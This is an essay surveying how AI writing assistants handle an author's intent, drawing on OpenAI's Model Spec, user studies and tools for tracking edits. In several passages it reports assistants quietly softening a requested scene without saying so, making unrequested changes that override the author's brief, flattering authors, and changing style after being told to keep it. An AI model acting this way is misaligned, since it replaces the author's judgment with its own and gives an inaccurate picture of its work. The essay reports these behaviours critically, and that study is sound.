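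A developmental editor works earlier, on plot and structure, and often writes the author a long letter. The editor may say that the novel has no ending, but the author does the rewriting, so even severe criticism changes nothing in the book until she acts on it.

Ghostwriters control far more of the text. When a client describes her childhood, the ghostwriter has no sentences to follow literally and has to work from her purpose. Long interviews provide evidence of that purpose, and the client normally approves the manuscript. An assistant that drafts whole chapters is doing a ghostwriter's job, often from a brief of only a few lines.

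Editors sometimes overstep these roles. Gordon Lish cut Raymond Carver's stories so heavily for a 1981 collection that Carver begged him to stop its publication. Lish ended one story during a phone call, cutting Carver's ending, in which grieving parents accept bread from a baker. Carver later published the longer version, but the collection helped make his reputation, so an editor who overrides an author can produce admired work. This is a weaker argument for letting an assistant override an author, because Lish had unusual taste, whereas a model's default style tends toward common choices.

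A copyeditor typically marks every change and returns the manuscript once or twice, while an assistant may return a new version hundreds of times without marking the changes. A query in the margin is useful only if the author can see what changed in the text beside it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by source (OpenAI, 2025). Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, a request for a cruel mother should override any default that would make her dialogue polite.

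OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with an earlier version and found that the ranking was fundamentally unchanged and that the document as a whole was similar in philosophy and practice.

The 2025 version tells the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, considering the user's likely goals and the context as well as the wording. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask. A model that did this would read the request for a weightier ending together with the brief and try to add weight while leaving the call unanswered.

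However, the model may pursue only goals that the user has stated or that her instructions logically imply. In OpenAI's example, it can advise someone on a dispute with a colleague but must never message the colleague on its own. A co-writing model would break this rule if the novelist asked only for a smoother transition and it made the mother more likable because readers enjoy likable mothers.

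OpenAI also wants the model to keep its actions narrow and their side effects small. Its examples concern purchases, emails and deleted files, but an unrequested change three paragraphs away from the requested one is also a side effect, and models often make such changes. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision lets users override this rule, so an author who wants the model to rewrite freely can still ask it to.

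If the model can't follow an instruction, it should say so clearly and carry out the rest, or refuse if it has no way to proceed.

The 2026 revision directly addresses the conflict between obeying instructions literally and serving the user's purpose. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which only follows instructions literally fails in situations users didn't anticipate, but that one which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. OpenAI instead wants the model to raise things that might change the user's mind, such as the chance that she will regret sending an angry email, without acting as though she had already changed it. The 2025 version similarly compared the model to a conscientious employee, who can push back politely but respects the user's final decision. Both versions come close to recommending that an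 assistant voice disagreement and then follow the author.

One default in the 2025 version works badly for unusual authors. When instructions are ambiguous, the model should assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person and a weak preference for kindness and a few other good things. OpenAI adds that these assumptions must never override instructions, so they shouldn't soften a mother whom the brief calls unsympathetic. But the novelist never said that the mother must not apologize, and an average, reasonable person might well want her to. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision removed some of the material on kindness, and he considers the removal a mistake.

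### How later instructions can erode a brief

Under the 2025 rules, an instruction no longer applies once a later message of equal rank contradicts it, overrides it or "otherwise makes it irrelevant." Authors need this rule because without it, the novelist couldn't move her book into the past tense at chapter nine.

The rule determines which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow, but not how much of the book that instruction applies to. Suppose the novelist asks for the mother to be less harsh at a funeral in chapter three, to bring soup when the daughter is ill in chapter seven, and to be missed a little in chapter eleven. Each request is later and more specific than the brief, so the model should follow it. When she then asks for chapter twelve without describing the mother, the model could reasonably infer that the three exceptions have replaced the original commitment.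 It could write a kind mother without clearly breaking any rule, although the novelist never chose to make her kind beyond those three moments.

If the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to assume, where plausible, that the earlier context still applies, using cues such as the time between messages. The time between messages could mislead the model when the user is working on a novel, because a three-week gap may only mean that the author was writing a chapter by herself.

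The 2026 revision narrows the gap. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, the model should no longer treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user presents it that way. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Under these rules, the soup would stay in chapter seven. They could also weaken the brief if the novelist gave it while discussing only the first chapter, so she should state that it covers the whole book.

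Where she puts the brief also matters. In the 2025 version, the model's own replies have no authority, and neither does quoted material unless a valid instruction grants it. This protects the novelist, because the doorway line that the model wrote can't become an instruction to keep the mother kind. But a brief that exists only inside a pasted document might not count as an instruction either. She can avoid this by telling the model in her own message to follow the brief.

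In very long conversations, the model may lose the brief, and no ranking of instructions can solve that problem. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT truncates conversations that are too long for the model to process, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and that the user may not know what is still available to the model. The brief is usually among the oldest messages. If it is dropped, the model can follow every instruction it still has and resolve the ending anyway. It also has no basis for reporting the failure, because it no longer has the instruction it failed to follow.

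In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that tone and style can adapt to context, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks, and shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes." OpenAI guards an author's brief less firmly, but the same reasoning would suit an author's commitments. If an author has asked for an unresolved ending, for example, the assistant could keep to that until she says plainly that she is dropping it. Writers who discover their stories as they go would find it tiresome to announce decisions they had barely made, so the author should choose which commitments get this protection.

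### When the author's wishes are hard to follow

Some authors want the model to lead. Three of the professional writers who tested Wordcraft gave up their planned stories for the ones its output suggested, and a model that refused to lead would have gone against their wishes. But an author who lets the model decide the plot may discover later that she has also let it decide what a character, such as the mother, is like.

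One possible compromise comes from OpenAI's rules for agents, the AI systems that book travel or change code with little supervision. The user and the model agree in advance which smaller goals the model may pursue and when it must stop for approval. The model must stay within those limits even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. The novelist could let the assistant invent anything in the middle chapters but require it to ask before it changes the mother or the ending.

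If an author's plan seems weak, for example because evidence suggests that readers will hate its unresolved ending, most authors would want to know before they spend another year on it. But a model's standard for a good ending comes partly from raters who tend to favor familiar writing, so its criticism may just reflect its default style. Repeating the criticism makes this worse, because a novelist who hears after every chapter that her ending is too bleak may give in because she is tired of arguing.

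It therefore seems reasonable for the assistant to object once, tie the objection to something she has said she wants, and then write the bleak ending as well as it can. A halfhearted attempt would make her plan look worse than it is. OpenAI argues against letting models decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. Models that quietly repaired weak plots would give it a similar influence over taste.

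Published examples don't help much with such cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the 2026 revision is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do when the decision is difficult. For instance, it is fairly clear what the sender of an angry email would want after calming down, but not what a novelist writing a bleak book would want.

A change of mind can also look like a slip. After eight chapters in the present tense, the novelist asks for chapter nine in the past tense. She might be marking a jump in time, or she might have forgotten which tense the book is in. The 2025 version tells the model to be careful when a user may have misremembered something, and to lean toward asking before any action that could have serious consequences. It also warns against asking trivial questions, and notes that constant requests for approval can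 train people to approve everything.

Whether to ask depends on the chance of a slip, p, the cost of repairing it later, C, and the cost of answering a question, q. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × C > q

Suppose an author asks the assistant to change the tense, one such request in 20 is a slip, and converting the next three chapters back would take three hours. Not asking would lose her an average of nine minutes (0.05 × 180), while answering a question takes one minute, so the assistant should ask. If the request concerns a comma that she could fix in 30 seconds, not asking would lose her an average of 1.5 seconds, so the assistant should make the change without asking. This assumes that she reads the question. If she has started approving nine out of ten questions without reading them, asking about the tense saves only about 0.9 minutes on average.

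The repair cost rises with every chapter she adds, so the best time to ask is before the first one in the new tense.

### Softening a scene without telling the author

Suppose the novelist asks for a scene in which the mother locks her daughter out in the snow and laughs. The assistant writes one in which the mother locks the door, hesitates and cries. If it doesn't mention the difference, the novelist may decide that the scene lacks force and blame her own idea.

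Some limits on content are legitimate, and a few apply even to fiction. The 2025 version forbids sexual material involving minors, including in stories. A cautious company might also argue that the model can't tell whether it is talking to a novelist or a distressed teenager. These are reasons to decline part of a request, but not to hide the refusal. A novelist who is told about the refusal can write the scene herself.

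OpenAI's published rules say that the model should refuse only when a rule requires it, and should be explicit when it can't fulfill an instruction. If a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, OpenAI considers it a violation for the model to first emphasize the need to justify the company ethically. Similarly, a novelist shouldn't have to justify writing a cruel mother before the assistant helps.

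In September 2025, OpenAI moved from its earlier style of refusal to what it calls safe completion, in which the model gives the help it safely can. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company expected this to make responses near safety limits more helpful and more transparent. In fiction, that transparency depends on telling the author that a scene has been softened, because a softened scene looks finished and lacks the obvious gap of a partial answer to a chemistry question. Even Thomas Bowdler, the source of the word "bowdlerize," announced on the title page of *The Family Shakespeare* that he had left out words unfit to read aloud to a family.

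A duty to disclose would probably miss many cases, though. It works when a rule has stopped the model from writing something, but not when the softening comes from default style, since the mother did lock the door as requested. To catch the softening, the assistant would have to compare its scene with the request and report that the laugh had become tears. It might still dismiss the difference, as one of Kaliutau's judge models did with a change from "often" to "always."

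### Whether deference becomes flattery

A serious objection to deference is that a model trained to follow authors may also learn to praise them. The novelist's assistant would then call every chapter excellent, and she would lose a useful early reader. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings could encourage both obedience and praise.

An assistant can defer to the author when changing the text without flattering the author in its comments. A developmental editor can write a blunt letter without altering a word of the manuscript, and an assistant can praise a chapter warmly but return it with half the sentences replaced. Tukkinen met both undeserved praise and an unwanted rewrite in the same project, and a less deferential model wouldn't necessarily have been more honest.

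OpenAI takes a similar position in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, where the conscientious employee "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)." The 2026 revision keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. If the novelist asks whether her ending works, the answer shouldn't depend on how much she seems to hope it does. The revision also drops most of OpenAI's detailed style rules so that style can follow the user's preferences. Together, these policies favor an assistant that adapts its prose to the author while keeping its criticism steady, which is roughly what an author needs.

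Honest comments protect an author only if she acts on them. Röttger and colleagues showed writers warnings about what AI tends to do in general, and these had no reliable effect on how much the writers edited. A comment on a specific passage, such as a note that a phone call resolves the story's ending, may work better because it gives the author something specific to check.

### What is known about compliance

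A published norm does not show how a model behaves. OpenAI states that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, which it usually writes to describe behavior up to three months ahead. It explains that training can lag behind revisions, accidentally teach conflicting behavior, or miss unusual situations. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

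*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of compliance with its Model Spec, which cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of representative scenarios. OpenAI believes the results show real and broad improvement across successive models, although the comparison slightly disadvantages older models by holding them to newer policies. OpenAI is assessing its own models against its own document, and the tests predate the 2026 rules on context. A small set of scenarios spread over so many rules also can't show how well a model keeps to a novelist's brief through 50 edits.

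Flattery was still a concern in October 2026. On the day it released the revised Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers with less "overly flattering language," as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records. The update applied to the free and cheapest plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro. It suggests that OpenAI considered the earlier answers too flattering, but it doesn't show how often they were or whether the change worked.

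Studies of writing give more direct evidence, though none was designed to test the Spec. In van Nuenen's experiment, models from three companies kept changing authors' style after being explicitly asked to preserve it, which met neither the letter nor the spirit of the instruction.

KIberblick suggests that users ask the model why it personalized an answer, because the 2026 rules require it to explain accurately how it used context. The novelist could similarly ask which of her instructions applied when the model wrote the last page. She has found a problem if the answer omits her instruction to leave the ending unresolved, but she still has to read the page if the answer includes it, because the model may not have followed it.

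## Tools that help authors keep control

Some tools make pages easier for the novelist to check by limiting what the model can write or having it comment instead of rewrite. Others keep the author's plan in view or mark which words came from the model. Evaluations of these tools mostly measure how authors felt or how much text changed, and rarely whether the finished text kept to the author's intent, so it helps to ask how each tool would have handled the three edits to the novel.

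### Limiting what the model may write

*Who Owns the Text?* tests an editor that suggests one sentence at a time, of at most 30 tokens, and only when the writer asks. In an online study, 176 people each wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma," which the editor presented as a style and tone coach. About 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from accepted suggestions. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Mental effort was also about 0.9 points lower for both.

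Short suggestions therefore didn't prevent a loss of ownership. They may have reduced it, but the study didn't test longer suggestions for comparison. Some of the loss may also come from differences between genres, because people may feel differently about a cover letter than about an email whether or not a model helps.

The study assigned personalization at random. Half of the participants supplied a sample of their writing, which GPT-4o summarized as five traits, such as tone and sentence structure. The editor added those traits to the prompt for every suggestion. These participants rated their ownership 0.43 points higher, which made up only part of the loss in ownership. They also took about five percentage points more of their text from the model. Without personalization, suggestions often used stock phrases such as "innovative mindset" or sounded more confident than the writer's own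 sentences.

Personalization might make drift harder to notice. If the line about the mother in the doorway had matched the novelist's style exactly, it would still have hinted at a kinder mother, and the novelist would have had one less reason to question it.

In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested short continuations that appear without a request. Thirty people used four versions of a writing tool. The first waited for requests, and the second made suggestions based on the text so far. The third also drew on how the writer had responded to earlier suggestions, and the fourth adapted when and how it intervened. Editing took an average of 46 minutes with the first version and 31 to 33 minutes with the others. Writers accepted 19% of suggestions from the second version, 22% from the third and 28% from the fourth.

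Fang and colleagues treat accepting a suggestion as a sign that it matched the writer's intent. Writers could also have accepted suggestions because they had become less critical, as some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed had.

A simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring intent. Fang and colleagues took 60 human-written articles, had models continue them from 1,688 points, and used a judge model to compare the continuations with what the authors had written next. With access to the interaction history, GPT-5.1 produced an acceptable continuation 24% of the time in scientific fields and 14% of the time in creative ones. The test is strict, since an author might have welcomed a different sentence, but it suggests that a model predicting a novelist's next line will usually miss what she had in mind.

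An author can also put part of the text off limits. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a tool in which double parentheses mark words an AI agent may edit and double angle brackets mark words it must leave exactly as they are. The novelist could protect her last lines, "It rings. I count. I stop at nine." A program can easily check that they survived by comparing characters. But the text around them can still change what they mean. If the model adds a letter of apology to the page before, the unanswered phone becomes the daughter's rejection of her mother.

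### Keeping comments apart from the text

When a model only comments, the writer makes every change herself. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that works this way. The writer asks about the whole document, for example where the verb tenses disagree, and the model returns comments that each quote the words they refer to. The add-in discards any comment whose quotation it can't find in the document. If the quoted words occur more than once, it expands the quotation to the surrounding sentence or paragraph until only one place matches. It also tracks later edits, so the model can take them into account when the writer returns to a comment.

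Twenty-two university students used both the add-in and an ordinary chat panel to revise sample essays from college-level tests. They had eight minutes per essay. With each interface, they revised one essay for language and another for structure.

| Measure | Chat | Anchored comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, language task | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure task | 186 | 69 |
| Share of essay changed, language task | 22.5% | 6.8% |
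| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with having been in control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 52 | 81 |

On the structure task, the share of the essay that changed didn't clearly differ between the interfaces. This matters for the novelist because her requests for a clearer motive and a weightier ending are closer to structural revision than to fixing grammar.

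The experiment also varied several things at once. The chat panel's replies averaged about 300 words, and one student "kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." The anchored version gave about 15 comments per task, averaging 29 words each. The benefit may therefore have come more from getting advice in small pieces than from where it appeared. If so, an author could get much of the benefit by asking an ordinary chatbot to comment rather than rewrite.

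The students were revising other people's essays, so they had no plan of their own for the text to depart from. Their ratings show that they felt responsible for the revision, but can't show whether anchored comments keep a text close to its author's intent.

A tool can also make the model's text less finished. *Ai.llude* (2024) compared fluent continuations with "intermediate" suggestions designed to encourage rewriting. The fluent ones made writing easier, while the intermediate ones supported more reflection.

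Commercial tools had adopted only part of the commenting approach by 2025. Lou and colleagues report that ChatGPT's Canvas could attach suggestions to a passage only after the author had selected it, so the author had to find the problem first. Grammarly found problems by itself, but mostly in grammar and spelling.

### Making the plan explicit

In Andersson and Elmqvist's tool TombWriter, a scene plan consists of beats, each describing one dramatic action. The writer can write a beat herself, have the model work out what the characters would do next, or specify an outcome and have the model find a way to reach it. Each beat updates a description of the current situation, and characters remember earlier beats in later scenes.

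The novel's last scene might have two beats, "The phone rings nine times" and "The daughter counts and doesn't answer." If the model had her answer anyway, the novelist could catch the mistake by comparing the page with those two beats. Beats would have helped less with the line about the mother in the doorway, because it changed her mainly through tone, and a list of events conveys little about tone. The model would probably have added that line while turning a beat about a broken arm into prose, the stage at which one of TombWriter's users reported losing control.

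Andersson and Elmqvist had no comparison group and didn't count departures from the plan, so their interviews can't show whether beats kept the stories closer to what the writers wanted.

*CoWriter* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent leads the author through setting a goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting and revising, and asks for her views at each step. A log shows her stated goal and the steps completed. A separate reviewer agent sees the draft, the goal and the source documents, but not the conversation that produced the draft. For comparison, fourteen graduate students wrote one blog post with this system and another with the same model in a plain chat and canvas.

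Eleven participants said they would rather publish the post written with CoWriter under their own name, and one chose the other post. Participants also tended to feel that the CoWriter post better expressed their style and intended points. With CoWriter, each revision changed 38% less text, but there were 13 revisions per session instead of 9, so the total change fell by only about 10%.

In these studies of human authors, having a written plan was associated with better ratings, but none of the results measures departures from the plan, so they don't show that it reduces drift. Amar and colleagues recorded each author's goal but don't report checking the finished posts against it. The two systems also differed in many ways, so the written goal may have contributed little to the ratings.

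The most direct evidence on departures comes from tests without human authors. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, a model narrated 100 stories based on film plots while a simulated player tried to derail them, and each story stopped at the first conflict. With HiAgent, a memory system that organizes and summarizes earlier events, GPT-4o-mini broke a plot commitment in 4% of stories, down from 26%. But it failed to respond properly to the player's action in 38%, up from 13%.

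Stories with HiAgent also lasted longer, averaging 30 turns instead of 22, so rates per turn are a fairer comparison. Broken commitments fell from about 1.2 to 0.13 per 100 turns, but failures to respond to the player rose from about 0.6 to 1.3, probably because the summaries lost the details of what the player had done.

An assistant with the same weakness might keep the novel's ending unresolved but mishandle the change the novelist just requested. The result may not carry over, because GPT-4o-mini is old and a memory summary isn't the same as an author's plan. Still, a test of a planning tool should measure both how well the assistant keeps to the plan and how well it makes requested changes, because a tool could improve one while making the other worse.

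### Showing what came from the model

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) describe an editor they built to show how closely a draft resembles the AI text its writer has consulted. The writer pastes the AI's replies into a side panel, and bars beside the draft rise and fall as she writes.

Four university students tried the tool while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting in a passage, and another tried to push the bars down. A third decided that they "could rely more on" the AI. The study shows that writers can notice the bars and react to them, but with four participants and no comparison condition, it can't show that anyone's text came closer to what they meant.

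The bars are also hard to interpret, as the main experiment in the same paper shows. Its 47 participants each wrote two pieces about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion on the screen. On a scale from 0 to 1, vocabulary overlap with the suggestion averaged 0.108 for people who had seen it and 0.093 for people who hadn't. So about 86% of the score would have been there without the suggestion, because everyone was writing about the same story. A novelist can't get this baseline for her own book, since nobody else is writing the same scene.

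Paraphrasing would lower some of the bars but leave the model's idea in place. Zindulka and colleagues' participants found ideas in this form the hardest to attribute.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) tries to trace ideas instead of wording in peer reviews written with AI help. A judge model labels each AI-written sentence by how far it could be inferred from what the human reviewer supplied. If this method were applied to the novel, the mother's double shift would count as the model's idea, because it doesn't follow from anything the novelist had written. But an idea that the novelist had in mind and never wrote down would also count as the model's.

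A history of requests helps authors find drift more directly. In Reactant, the author types each request into the draft, beside the passage it concerns, and the software saves the request with the text as it was before and after the change. The agent must list what it added, deleted and reworded, and the software checks that the list covers every difference between the two versions. Later, the author can click on a word to see which request introduced it, or trace a passage back through earlier versions. The software can't check whether a rewording kept the meaning.

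Three of Xiao's academic colleagues used Reactant for more than four months and made at least 100 requests each. In a paper written with a student, one traced a puzzling passage to a vague instruction that had also led the agent to change another file. Another compared versions several requests apart to see the combined effect of those requests, and authors need this kind of comparison to find drift. However, these are informal reports about academic work, and Reactant handles only plain-text formats such as Markdown and LaTeX.

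Some current products have similar features. According to Xiao, Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and can replay a writing session, and the coding agent Claude Code saves a copy of the files with each prompt. If a prompt contains several requests, one saved copy can cover several decisions. Word and Google Docs also keep earlier versions of a document. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) argues for a fuller record of the AI's role in each segment of a text, including intent and control, and finds that no existing scheme covers all of this compactly.

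### A working procedure for the novelist

The novelist can use most of these ideas with an ordinary chatbot and a word processor by following the steps below, but no one has tested the whole procedure.

1. Record the commitments before the first request. Each needs a test that a reader could apply, such as "a reader can't tell whether the two of them reconcile." The novelist should say that the list covers the whole book and include it with every substantial request. This step is partly tested: a memory system helped a model keep plot commitments, and CoWriter users gave good ratings to a process that began with a stated goal. The effect on drift in a human author's book is inferred.

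2. Ask for comments before asking for a rewrite. For chapter six, she could ask, "Which sentence left you unsure why the mother is absent?" If she then wants new wording, she should limit the request to one passage. Students who worked from comments changed less text when fixing language, but the benefit for fiction is inferred.

3. Inspect the differences before accepting a new version. Word's comparison feature can show changes outside the passage she asked about. For each added sentence, she should ask what it does to the commitments as well as whether it works. Warmth deserves particular attention, because *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) found that models followed the emotional tone of human storytellers but made it more positive. The comparison feature works, but its effect on drift is inferred.

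4. Check the commitments at intervals, perhaps after every chapter. She can open a new chat, supply the list with the old and new passages, and ask for quotations that count against each commitment. She should also read all of the mother's scenes in order, which could reveal a gradual change that no single edit shows. A checklist helped judge models catch small changes of meaning in expository prose, but its value for characters and endings is inferred.

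5. Log deliberate changes of plan. One dated line is enough to record what changed, which chapters it affects and where the idea came from. This step is inferred from the definition of drift.

The procedure would probably have caught the ending first. The added lines "At nine I pick up. She says my name" fail the test in step 1, and comparing the two versions would have highlighted them. The doorway line might well have passed on its own, but the novelist would have seen its effect more clearly after chapter six, when reading the mother's scenes together.

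Contradictions need a separate check, since a story can be consistent with every commitment and still contain a wrong date. Li and colleagues, who built ConStory-Bench, found that models' errors were concentrated in facts and timing and tended to occur in predictable parts of a story.

### The cost in effort

If the novelist makes 300 requests in a year, spending two minutes inspecting each result and half an hour checking each of 30 chapters, the checking takes 25 hours. That is modest for a book but could cancel out much of the time the assistant saves. The work is also tiring. In the AnchoredAI experiment, students rated the comments as far more mentally demanding than the chat panel, although tasks took about as long with either one.

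Lou and colleagues consider the extra effort useful because it comes from thinking about each change. That may be true of a one-hour session, but over a year, a tired author may start to approve changes without reading them.

More involvement doesn't always feel like more work, though. CoWriter asked its 14 users far more questions than the plain chat did, yet nine found it less demanding and three found it more demanding. The agent kept track of what to do next, which may have saved them effort. A novelist could have an assistant remind her when a chapter check is due and put the old and new passages side by side, but she would still have to judge whether the mother has changed.

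She can also check the riskier edits more carefully. If she asks the AI only to fix typos, she can compare the two versions and see within seconds whether anything else changed. A scene between the mother and the daughter is worth reading slowly, even if she asked for only a small change.

### When the brief gets in the way

A brief that never changes can limit a book. Wan and Chen's writing system gives the model the full outline, described as "frozen," before every chapter. That makes sense when a model writes alone, but an author who works out her story as she writes may find in chapter 12 that the outline was wrong. Amar and colleagues also caution that creative writers may want less guidance than CoWriter gives.

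*MUSE* (2026), a system for generating stories, plans more flexibly when it writes serial fiction. Its top-level plan records the story's direction and the limits of its world but doesn't fix a distant climax. One ledger lists the mysteries and promises the story has opened and flags any that are overdue. Another records facts, including which ones have replaced older ones. The plan can therefore change while a record of what it used to be remains.

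The novelist could do something similar by marking each commitment as firm, provisional or undecided. An undecided entry might read, "I don't know whether the mother ever apologizes. Ask me before she does." This would prevent the model from settling the question by accident, without forcing the novelist to decide early. It would also make explicit something she might otherwise have left unstated.

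A firm commitment can still be too simple. A model given the note "unsympathetic mother" before every scene may write her as a villain. Two of TombWriter's users noticed this kind of typecasting. The brief could describe the mother at her best, or name the one chapter in which the reader should pity her.

When the novelist wants surprises, she can make a copy of the manuscript and let the model write in it without the brief. She can then move anything she likes into the real draft and record the change in the log. No study has tested this arrangement either, but it lets her explore without changing the book by accident. After a few months, she could also use the log to count how many of her changes of plan began with a suggestion from the model.
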